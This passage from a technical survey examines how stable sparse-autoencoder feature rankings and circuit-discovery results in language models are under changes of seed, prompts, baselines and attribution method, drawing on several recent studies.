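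In real dictionaries, the choice between best-match and one-to-one rules seems to matter little. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same fraction of shared features either way, and Gerasimov and colleagues found a Jaccard index of 0.978 between the sets of features matched under the two rules. Requiring the encoders to agree as well can matter much more. In Jedryszek and Crook's *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), one group of SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits had a decoder match for 48% of features, but less than 2% still matched when the encoders also had to agree. For SAEs trained with a weight penalty on a small language model, the drop was smaller, from about 50% to 35%.

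The share of features counted as stable also depends on the threshold. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the share fell for every type of SAE, but the order of the types stayed broadly the same. Comparisons that use the same rule are therefore more trustworthy than any absolute percentage.

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) avoids the threshold by averaging the absolute cosine over all one-to-one pairs. In the small example this gives (0.95 + 0.20 + 0.75)/3 = 0.63. But an average of 0.80, which the paper reports for TopK SAEs, could mean that every feature has a partner at 0.80, or that three-quarters have a perfect partner and the rest have one at 0.20. The absolute value also treats exactly opposite directions as a perfect match, though steering with them would have opposite effects to first order.

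After matching, a feature from the first list can be missing from the second because it has no partner in the second dictionary or because its partner ranks below the cutoff. Suppose 80 features in the first top 100 have partners, and 60 of those partners are in the second top 100. The shared fraction is 0.60 overall but 0.75 among features with partners. Reporting both figures helps separate a change in the dictionary from a change in the ranking.

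### Items, subspaces and effects

Matching tests whether the individual items on a list reappear. Even if they don't, the subspace they span (all the directions that combinations of them can produce) may be stable, and the effect of removing them may be too.

Suppose one dictionary has three directions at right angles, and another has these mixtures of them instead:

(⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

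The new directions are also at right angles to each other. No cosine between an old direction and a new one exceeds 0.67, so none of them match under the usual rule, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this problem with artificial data. They made 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing.

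A stable subspace is weaker evidence than a stable item, since it can't support a claim about one particular feature. Subspaces also overlap by chance. A random subspace with r of d dimensions captures, on average, a fraction r/d of any vector's squared length. For 100 independent directions in 768 dimensions, that is 13%. The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of around 60% of the total, so an overlap of 60% between two such subspaces is about what we would expect by chance.

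A researcher can compare the effects of a feature and its partner from the other dictionary by ablating each one separately and checking whether the model's output changes in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applies this test to image models. The two ablations often have similar effects, but the cosine between the decoder directions doesn't predict when they will, so a researcher has to run the ablations even when the cosine is high.

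Effects can also stay the same while the listed features change, even within one dictionary. If two features are nearly interchangeable, one may make the list with some prompts and the other with different prompts. The ordinary Jaccard index counts this swap as complete disagreement about that place on the list. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) tests measures that account for similarity between features, and their results differ strongly from those of an unadjusted measure. For whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues report the Jaccard index separately from the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

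### Why a stable list can be wrong

None of these measures compares a list with the truth. Medical data show how much difference this can make. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes*, ranked 1,908 diagnosis codes by their value for predicting opioid use disorder, using the health records of 11.8 million patients. They tested four methods by bootstrap:

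- **Gradient sensitivity** measures how strongly each code would affect a simple model at the start of training.
- **Recurrence enrichment** measures how much more often a code recurs in patients with the disorder.
- **LightGBM-SHAP** attributes the predictions of a tree-based model to individual codes.
- **Elastic net** uses the size of the coefficients in a penalised regression.

They also trained a transformer on only the selected codes and scored its predictions by the area under the precision–recall curve, where higher is better.

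| Method | Jaccard index, top 100 | Jaccard index, top 300 | Prediction score, top 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sensitivity | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.247 |
| Recurrence enrichment | 0.950 | 0.898 | 0.191 |
| LightGBM-SHAP | 0.765 | 0.786 | 0.228 |
| Elastic net | 0.689 | 0.684 | 0.189 |

In a typical pair of resamples, the top-100 lists shared about 99 codes under the most stable method and 82 under the least stable. The most stable method also gave the best predictions, but stability wasn't a reliable guide to quality. Recurrence enrichment was much more stable than LightGBM-SHAP, yet its codes predicted the disorder less well. Recurrence enrichment is stable because it ranks codes by simple averages over a huge number of patients, which resampling barely changes. A list of the first 100 codes in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable, with a Jaccard index of 1.

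The methods also disagreed with each other. The top 100 codes from gradient sensitivity, LightGBM-SHAP and recurrence enrichment were compared in pairs, and the three pairs shared 60, 56 and 38 codes. Gradient sensitivity and recurrence enrichment each reproduced at least 97 of their own top 100 codes on average, but they shared at most 60 with each other.

Attribution scores can be consistently wrong. For example, a first-order score can underestimate a saturated feature in every bootstrap sample. Irrelevant features can also recur across samples. Werner (2022) warns in *Loss-guided Stability Selection* that on noisy data, a procedure may select irrelevant variables more often than relevant ones.

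In one simulation by Nogueira and colleagues, 50 of the 100 variables were relevant and strongly correlated with each other. When they tuned the lasso, a standard selection method, for stability as well as fit, its final list contained no irrelevant variables but left out 39 of the 50 relevant ones. The elastic net, which tends to keep correlated variables together, selected all 50 in every resample, with a stability of 0.98. A researcher who had only the lasso's results, and didn't already know which variables were relevant, would have had no reason to suspect that most of them were missing.

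## Changing the prompts

Researchers build a ranking from a sample of prompts, and a different sample would give every feature a slightly different average score. Most of these differences are harmless, since a feature that drops from 12th to 15th is still in the top 100. At the cutoff, though, a tiny difference in score decides whether a feature is included.

### Why a cutoff magnifies noise

Suppose two features are competing for the last place on the list. Averaged over every prompt the researcher might have used, the first scores 1.0 and the second 0.9, so the first deserves the place. But the scores vary from prompt to prompt, and each feature's standard deviation is as large as its mean. If the two features' scores are independent, the difference between their averages over n prompts has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of

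√(1.0² + 0.9²) / √n = 1.35 / √n

With 35 prompts this is 0.23, more than twice the true difference, and the wrong feature gets the place in about 33% of samples. With 1,000 prompts it is 0.043, and the wrong feature gets the place in only about 1% of samples. The same calculation for other amounts of noise gives these chances of a wrong order:

| Standard deviation of each score | 35 prompts | 148 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
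|---|---|---|---|
| Half the mean | 19% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| Equal to the mean | 33% | 18% | 1% |
| Twice the mean | 41% | 33% | 12% |

The row that applies to the two OpenAI case studies, which used 35 and 148 pairs, depends on how much the scores varied across pairs.

The figures also depend on the two features' scores being independent. If both features tend to score high on the same prompts, much of the noise cancels when we subtract one score from the other. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the 33% to about 9%. Closer average scores make errors more likely. If the first feature led by 1% instead of 10%, the wrong feature would rank higher about 41% of the time even with 1,000 prompts. A long list may have many such near-ties around its last few places, in which case some of its members will change with every sample even though the average scores barely move.

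### Redrawing the prompts

To measure how noisy the scores of a circuit's connections are, Méloux and colleagues ablated connections in GPT-2 small one at a time on individual prompts and recorded the exact effects. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. When they used gradient estimates instead, which are the usual shortcut, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So which connections matter differs between prompts, and gradient estimates add further noise, which moves a researcher from the first row of the table above to the second or beyond. Exact effects take so much compute that this comparison covers only one small model and two tasks.

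To test how the noise affects a finished circuit, they drew 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset and searched for a circuit in each, using a version of integrated gradients. The search starts with the 30 highest-scoring connections and adds more until they form a path from the model's input to its output. They also tried two other changes, generating entirely new datasets of the same kind and replacing the prompts with paraphrases.

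The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561 for bootstrap resamples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. For two lists of 100 items, these values would mean about 72, 88 and 89 items in common. The averages cover very different results, however:

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
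| Right name, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Right name, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Right name, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

(In the "later year" task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11".)

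GPT-2 small gave the same circuit every time on verb agreement. On the other two tasks, the Llama models gave circuits that typically shared only about half their connections. The three averages aren't quite comparable, because the paraphrase test left out verb agreement. Over the five rows that have all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

The bootstrap did much worse than new datasets, which is odd because two bootstrap resamples should, in theory, differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. On the name task, circuits from Llama-3.2-1B also disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap experiment but on only 15% in the experiment with new datasets. Resampling alone shouldn't cause such a gap. The paper used both an existing dataset and a prompt generator for this task, so the size or content of the data may have differed between the two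 experiments. If so, 0.561 partly reflects the particular datasets, and a researcher with more or better prompts might do considerably better.

In the Llama models, the bootstrap circuits for verb agreement disagreed with the full model on 75–80% of inputs, so they aren't good explanations of its behaviour, whether or not they are stable. Some circuits were also so small that replacing a single connection lowers the Jaccard index a great deal. When Méloux and colleagues compared scoring methods on the name task, the circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 12 connections. The instability in GPT-2 small on the name task is harder to dismiss, because those circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of inputs and still had an average index of 0.67.

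Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. To exceed 0.8, two lists of 100 items would need to share at least 89. Of the eight combinations in the table, only GPT-2 small on verb agreement passes. The paper doesn't explain how the threshold relates to what a safety claim needs.

These experiments covered three simple language tasks, models of up to about a billion parameters, and connections between components, not SAE features. Méloux and colleagues argue that the problem is more general, because any method that averages variable scores over a limited dataset and then applies a cutoff can turn small fluctuations into different lists. That argument applies to feature rankings too, but we can't infer from it how unstable they are.

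### Changing what the prompts are compared with

Activation patching compares each prompt with a second input, and the choice of that input also affects the list. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues made the second input by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, at nine levels from 0.01 to 5. As the noise grew, the search found different circuits in GPT-2 small, and the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2.

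Weak noise shows which components respond to a slight disturbance of the input, and strong noise shows which ones respond when little of the input is left. Both lists can be correct. The differences between them aren't sampling error, so using more prompts wouldn't remove them. A researcher who reports only one list should state the noise level, and anyone who claims to have found *the* components behind a behaviour needs to show that those components stay on the list over a range of noise levels.

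### A scoring rule that keeps the order

If part of the noise comes from the scoring formula, a better formula should produce more stable lists. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) tested this by replacing integrated gradients with a related score called conductance.

The earlier example of integrated gradients moved the feature's own activation in equal steps. The version that Wu and colleagues criticise moves the model's *input* in equal steps, and the activations inside the model follow at an uneven pace. It then averages the slopes from all the steps and multiplies by the total change in the activation, as if every step had contributed equally. Conductance weights each slope by how far the activation moved during that step:

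integrated gradients = (total change in activation) × (average slope)

conductance = Σ (slope at step s) × (change in activation during step s)

In a counterexample from the paper, the input moves in three steps. Component A's activation rises by ⅓, then 1, then ⅓. The output's slope with respect to A is 1 in the first and last steps and 0 in the middle one, so A contributes ⅓ + 0 + ⅓ = 0.67. Component B's activation rises by 1 in each step, with a constant slope of ⅓, so B contributes 1. Integrated gradients gives A a score of 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11 and B a score of 3 × ⅓ = 1, which ranks them in the wrong order. It counts A's large rise in the middle step, even though the output didn't respond to it. Conductance gives the correct scores, 0.67 and 1.

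Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks components correctly when the output is a sum of their separate contributions, because each score then equals the component's true contribution. Integrated gradients has no such guarantee. In a real model, components also act through one another, so the proof is a reason to prefer conductance but doesn't ensure a correct ranking.

They then tested both scores on four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. For each task they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. Across models, tasks and circuit sizes, the circuits from different samples overlapped more with conductance than with integrated gradients, or about the same amount. This is good evidence that some of the instability comes from the formula and that researchers can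 reduce it without extra computation. But conductance wasn't consistently better at finding circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour, so its lists weren't clearly more accurate.

### Prompts from different templates

In that experiment, Wu and colleagues analysed each prompt template separately. A template is a sentence pattern with slots for different words, such as "The [noun] next to the [nouns]". Their verb agreement task has 30 templates, counting singular and plural versions. To see whether the model handles all the templates the same way, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts.

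In GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost nothing. The paper reports that circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

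That conclusion may be too strong, because some of these templates arguably involve different tasks. The verb has to agree with the first noun after "The senator next to the teachers", but with the second after "The teachers the parent". A model might reasonably use different components for these.

The separation isn't always so complete. In a model built for code, circuits for different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.37 for choosing the right closing quotation mark and 0.39 for continuing an "else" or "elif" statement. At those values, two circuits of equal size share more than half their connections. Wu and colleagues had hoped that models trained to keep most of their weights at zero might use one circuit for all templates, but in a sparse model of similar quality the figures were no higher, at 0.31 and 0.39.

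Near-zero overlap between templates can be consistent with the 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, because the two studies used different methods. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit. Averaging can hide differences between templates.

Suppose half the prompts use template A and half use template B. Fifty features score 1 on A and 0 on B, and another 50 do the reverse. All 100 features then average 0.5 and make up the top 100. Any new dataset with roughly the same mix gives the same top 100, so the Jaccard index is 1, even though the lists for a single A prompt and a single B prompt would have no features in common. If the researcher keeps only the top 50, the list contains only A's features when 60% of the prompts use A, and only B's when 40% do.

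This could reconcile the two results, but it is still a conjecture. The paraphrase experiment didn't include verb agreement, where Wu and colleagues found the two separate groups, and paraphrasing may have changed the sentences less than switching templates does. The papers also used different scoring formulas and mostly different models. A direct test would average the scores within each template and compare the resulting lists.

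If the explanation is right, a bootstrap can overstate how stable the ranking is. Each resample has roughly the same mix of templates as the original dataset, so a ranking that barely changes across resamples may still change when users phrase their requests differently. A researcher can check for this by leaving out one template at a time.

### Features that switch off when the wording changes

SAE features add a further problem because a feature that is active on one prompt may be inactive on a paraphrase, whereas the connections in a circuit are always present. If the feature's activation falls to the baseline of zero, its attribution score also falls to zero.

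*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often features that were active on a text stayed active on paraphrases of it. It used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features active, and trained them on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. It also looked separately at rare features, which are active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs.

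Rare features stayed active on fewer paraphrases as k increased, from 64.5% with k = 32 to 59.1% with k = 64 and 49.7% with k = 128. The size of the dictionary hardly mattered. The SAEs with larger k also reconstructed the activations more accurately, so a researcher who chose an SAE by its reconstruction error would tend to pick one with less reliable rare features. Common features were much steadier, staying active on about 96% of paraphrases even in the largest SAE with k = 128.

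The reason is the same as for unstable top-k lists. As k grows, the scores around the SAE's cutoff become more crowded, and a slight change in the activation can push a feature out. In one example, a rare feature held the last of 128 places, only 0.022 above the cutoff. Paraphrasing the prompt moved it down to 155th, which made it inactive. Among the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it.

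Dropout can add a lot of noise to a ranking. Suppose a feature is active on only half the prompts and has an attribution score of 2 whenever it is active. Its mean score and standard deviation are both 1. Even with a perfect gradient estimate, this feature would be in the second row of the table at the start of this section.

Still, feature rankings may suffer less than these figures suggest. The features most likely to drop out are the weakest active ones, and a small activation usually means a small attribution score, so they may not be near the top of the list. The ranking method of Dupre la Tour and Mossing also avoids the problem because it doesn't use the encoder. And a feature that responds to one particular word should switch off when a paraphrase omits that word.

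Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a text before testing which features were active, although they had trained the SAEs on single tokens. Most attribution scores depend on dropout on individual tokens, which could be higher or lower than they measured.

Huang and colleagues also added a term to the SAE's training meant to keep a text's active features ranked above their competitors on its paraphrases. On new texts in GPT-2, this raised the share of rare features that stayed active from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The gain was much smaller in a Qwen model, where rare features were already stable, and there was none in Gemma-2-9B.

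### Different lists, one mechanism

Unstable lists may matter less than they seem to. If a model has several routes that do the same job, two analyses might find different routes and both be right. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and tests it in more depth than the other papers do.

In their main task, which is copying, the model receives a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to predict D. The rule never changes, but the researchers drew the words from four bands, ranked by how common the words were in the training data, and from a control set that mixed all four. In each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions, drawing new words each time, for a total of 75 circuits. Their algorithm removes connections one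 at a time and leaves out of the circuit those whose removal barely changes the output. It measures the effect of each removal directly, so noisy gradient estimates can't explain any differences between the circuits.

The circuits differed considerably, but mostly not because of the band. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, and two from the same band had an average of only 0.39. Nearly all of the difference therefore came from repeating the extraction, so it is little evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

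Despite this, the circuits worked almost equally well. A circuit kept 99–102% of its accuracy when tested on words drawn for another extraction from the same band. Some connections appeared in only one band's circuits. Adding these to the connections common to all bands improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. If the connections were specialised for rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones.

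A test like this is convincing only if it can detect different mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the two rules used separate components, circuits for different rules had an average Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This control makes the main result much more credible, although different mechanisms are easy to detect in tiny models with two deliberately separate rules.

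In the paper's largest model, the connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three recovered nearly all of it. When a model has interchangeable routes, keeping only the connections on every list can discard most of the mechanism, and keeping those on most lists works much better.

But the transfer between bands wasn't perfect. In the largest model, circuits from the two bands of more common words reached only 72% accuracy on the less common ones, compared with 92% in the other direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the smaller size of the circuits for common words. That is plausible, but it means those circuits were missing something useful. In a smaller experiment on verb agreement, the circuits again transferred well, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

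The larger gap in the evidence is that all the copying prompts shared one template, as did all the verb agreement prompts, so the results don't answer Wu and colleagues' finding about templates. Wu and colleagues give one example that points the other way. They took two agreement prompts with different templates, whose circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.13, and swapped the circuits. One circuit still worked fairly well on the other prompt. With the other circuit, the model went from favouring the right verb form by 0.07 in probability to favouring the wrong one by 0.22. That circuit needn't have pushed towards the wrong form. Everything outside it was fixed to values from a prompt that called for that form, so the model would also have given the wrong answer if the circuit did nothing. One pair of prompts proves little, but it shows that circuits with a low overlap sometimes do fail to transfer.

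The argument also can't account for all the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found. Two lists can be alternative versions of a mechanism only if each one reproduces the behaviour, and many of the Llama circuits didn't. The argument is a reasonable explanation for the more faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, and a researcher could test it by running each circuit on the data that produced the others.

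The most encouraging result for safety is that removing any one of the 75 circuits was enough to stop the copying, even though no two extractions produced the same list of connections. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed a circuit's connections and left the rest of the model intact, copying accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the circuits and to less than half a percent for the other six. However, the circuits contained hundreds or thousands of connections, and the paper didn't test SAE features. The top 100 features from a dictionary of two million are a much smaller part of the model, and removing them could easily leave another route to the behaviour intact.

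The claim that no worrying features rank high is also weaker when two features can do the same job, because the list may include only the one with the more harmless-sounding label.

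## Changing the attribution method

Even with the prompts fixed, changing the formula that turns activations into scores can change the feature ranking. People ran into this problem long before anyone ranked SAE features, when they scored a model's inputs, such as a loan applicant's income or the words in a news story. Their experience shows that rankings sometimes disagree because one is wrong, but often because the formulas measure different things.

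### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The data scientists mostly judged disagreement by the top inputs, typically the first five to ten, and 21 called this set the most critical piece of information. Eighteen counted a different order among the top inputs as disagreement, and 19 counted a different sign. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial under one method and against it under another. But 24 ignored differences in the size of the scores because they thought scores weren't comparable between methods.

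Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad are based on the slope of the output, which SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the example. Integrated gradients and gradient × input (attribution patching with a baseline of zero) combine the slope with the input's value. LIME and KernelSHAP change the inputs and measure how the output changes. LIME fits a simple linear model to the results, while KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an input over every order in which the inputs could be added.

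The methods often disagreed. On a neural network that classified defendants by their risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. The methods appeared to agree more on the top five inputs, but the model had only seven, so two random lists of five would share 3.6 on average. On a news classifier, most pairs of methods agreed on the word in fewer than 10% of the top 11 positions.

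For images, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored regions or individual pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions and shared about 95% of their top ones. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored pixels, and the correlation between their rankings was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they chose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

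### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed that two popular mathematical guarantees don't help with many practical questions, so a method's having the best guarantees isn't enough reason to trust it. Let f(x) be the model's output on an example x, r the baseline and φⱼ the score of input j.

A method is *complete* if the scores always add up to the change in output from the baseline:

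φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − f(r)

An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the output is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole output. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the family of methods that estimate Shapley values, have both properties.

Suppose a researcher wants to use such scores to predict whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. Take a model with one input, a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1, and compare two possibilities:

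f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the current value, so every complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. But the slope at the current value is 1 for the first function and −1 for the second, so the researcher can't tell from the score which way the output will move if the input changes slightly. A score of zero doesn't mean that the output will stay the same, either. The function x − x² is 0 at both points, so its input scores zero, but its slope at the current value is −1.

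The theorem extends this to any two local behaviours that a researcher might want to tell apart. Someone who ignored the scores and guessed "rising" with probability q would be right with probability q when the output was rising and 1 − q when it was falling, for a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that no rule based only on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total.

"Guarantee" means that the rule must work for every model in some class. The theorem assumes that this class contains many piecewise linear functions, which is normally true of neural networks, and that the baseline lies outside the range of values that the question is about. The theorem doesn't apply if the researcher already knows that the model is linear. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient when the question concerns a very small change, because the gradient answers that question directly.

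The theorem therefore doesn't show that integrated gradients is uninformative about any particular language model. The worst case could be rare in practice, although Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem also doesn't rule out finding the answer another way. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. For SAE features, that means using ablation and steering.

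The argument carries over to SAE features because the layers after the SAE also compute a function whose inputs include the feature activations. A positive score from integrated gradients doesn't guarantee that turning the feature up will increase the behaviour, and a score near zero doesn't guarantee that steering with the feature will have no effect. The second point matters for arguments that a model is safe because no worrying feature ranks high. Attribution patching with a single gradient isn't complete, so this theorem doesn't cover it, but it can still give misleading scores for saturated features.

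*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. This is wrong, because integrated gradients has both. The paper's own result concerns retrained models. Suppose two inputs carry nearly the same information, and one trained model relies more on the first while an equally good one relies more on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both models is wrong about one of them, unless it ranks the two inputs as tied.

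Caraker and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify that no ranking can simultaneously reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and order every input. Their theorem doesn't justify disagreement between two methods on one fixed model, because a given ablation has only one correct effect in that model.

### Lists that measure different things

Much of the disagreement may arise because the methods measure different things. In Krishna and colleagues' results on the data about defendants, the gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient × input and integrated gradients, but each method consistently disagreed with both methods in the other pair. We would expect this if the first pair measures how sensitive the output is to an input, and the second measures how much the input's current value contributes.

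Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested this explanation on artificial data with known effects. In one example, a neural network learned to predict a sum in which the input X₂ had an average value of 2 and a coefficient of 1. The methods gave X₂ different scores, though all of them described the network reasonably. The gradient was about 1 on every example, because the slope was always 1. Gradient × input averaged about 2. Integrated gradients also averaged about 2 with a baseline of zero, but its scores were centred on zero when the baseline was the average input.

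An example with two SAE features shows how the baseline alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose m, the number that measures the behaviour, is the sum of the two features' activations, z₁ + z₂. Feature 1 responds to English text, and its activation is 5 on this prompt and 4.5 on average over all prompts. Feature 2 responds to threats, and its activation is 2 on this prompt and 0.1 on average over all prompts.

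| Baseline | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.0 | 2.0 | English text |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.9 | Threats |

Ablation, attribution patching, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give these scores, with no approximation error or sampling noise, because m is a plain sum. The zero baseline shows how much each feature contributes to m on this prompt, so it suits a researcher who wants to know which feature's complete removal would lower m the most. A researcher looking for the cause of a harmful answer probably wants the average baseline, which shows what makes m higher than usual.

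When features interact, changing the baseline can also redistribute the credit for their joint effect. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of f = x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input a score of ½. From (1, 0), only the second input changes, so the scores are 0 and 1. By the same reasoning, a baseline of (0, 1) gives 1 and 0, which reverses the ranking from (1, 0).

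Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that they share a baseline, path and definition of a missing input. That seems too strict. In their example, the scores change with the baseline because the two inputs interact, and that interaction is a fact about the model. But they are right that such a disagreement doesn't show that either method is unreliable.

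They suggest checking a disagreement in order. A researcher first makes sure that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, then compares the baselines, and then measures each method's approximation error against a more expensive calculation. Only a disagreement that survives these checks counts as a substantive one. Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attribution scores. Their survey leaves out mechanistic interpretability, but the items that define the question are easy to translate:

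| What to report | Possible choices for SAE features |
|---|---|
| The output | Log-probability of a harmful answer, or its difference from that of a harmless one |
| The unit | A feature at one token, or its total over all tokens |
| The baseline | Zero, an average, or the value from a second prompt |
| The calculation | Exact ablation, one gradient, or integrated gradients with a stated number of steps |

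The other items to report are the method's mathematical properties, its random seeds and sampling error, a test of whether scrambling the model's weights changes the scores, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the method's known failures. For a ranking of SAE features, they also include the dictionary, the rule for averaging over prompts, and the cutoff.

Koenen and Wright attribute most of the disagreement between methods to different baselines. In their simulations, after they standardized the inputs, most methods other than plain gradients produced scores that correlated strongly with the true effects, although gradient × input did worse when the effects were nonlinear. But adding a constant to all of an input's scores can change the ranking without changing the correlation.

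The methods differed again when they were used to pick out the ten inputs that mattered from 20. Integrated gradients with an average baseline had nearly matched the Shapley-based methods on correlation but was clearly worse at this task. The plain gradient, which had done badly on correlation, was almost perfect when the effects were linear. The simulations also left out interactions and correlated inputs, which are both likely in a language model. They show that baselines can cause a lot of disagreement, but not that a common baseline would remove most of it for SAE features.

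### Predicting a behaviour and changing it

An even more basic difference between scores for language model features is whether they measure a feature's ability to predict a behaviour or to change it. Some researchers choose features whose activations predict a behaviour, for example by correlation or by the difference in average activation between two groups of prompts, and then steer or ablate those features to change the behaviour. Guo and colleagues examined whether predictive evidence justifies this use.

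In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical test of importance ranked 39 features for this task. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, but ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter of the size. They picked the example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

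They also proved that activation data generally can't determine what an intervention will do. The data show how the output varies in the directions in which the activations vary, but steering may push the activations in another direction. Suppose two features have the same activation on every prompt, z₁ = z₂, and m always equals that shared value. The data fit every formula of the form

m = a·z₁ + (1 − a)·z₂

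If the researcher raises z₁ by 1 and leaves z₂ alone, m changes by a, which could be any number, positive or negative. Correlations, group differences and probes (simple models trained to predict m from the activations) use only the observed data, which are the same whatever a is, so more prompts of the same kind wouldn't help determine a.

The general proof applies only when the average edit lies at least partly outside the space spanned by differences between the observed activations. This was nearly always true in the experiments. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most 11, so the differences within a group spanned at most ten dimensions, and typically almost all of the steering edit lay outside them. A much larger set of varied prompts could cover more directions, and the proof would then apply to fewer edits. A researcher with the model's weights can avoid the problem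 by computing the gradient, which shows how m responds in directions the prompts don't cover.

To explain why a probe's prediction is wrong, Guo and colleagues split the error into three parts. Let Δ be the edit to the activations on one prompt and g the gradient of m there, with a bar over a symbol for an average over prompts. The first-order effect of the intervention, α, is the average of Δ·g. The probe predicts a change of ρ instead. Finally, let v be the change in *all* the activations that usually goes with the change the edit makes to the probe's score. Then

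ρ − α = s + c − e

where

s = ρ − v·ḡ

c = v·ḡ − Δ̄·ḡ

e = α − Δ̄·ḡ

If we substitute the three definitions, everything cancels except ρ − α, so the equation is exact.

The term s, called the Stein residual in the paper, appears when the response is curved, as with the earlier S-shaped function σ. If one prompt has an activation of 0 and another has 6, a probe fits the straight line between the two outputs, which has a slope of 0.083. The effect of a small intervention depends on the local slopes at the two activations, which average 0.126.

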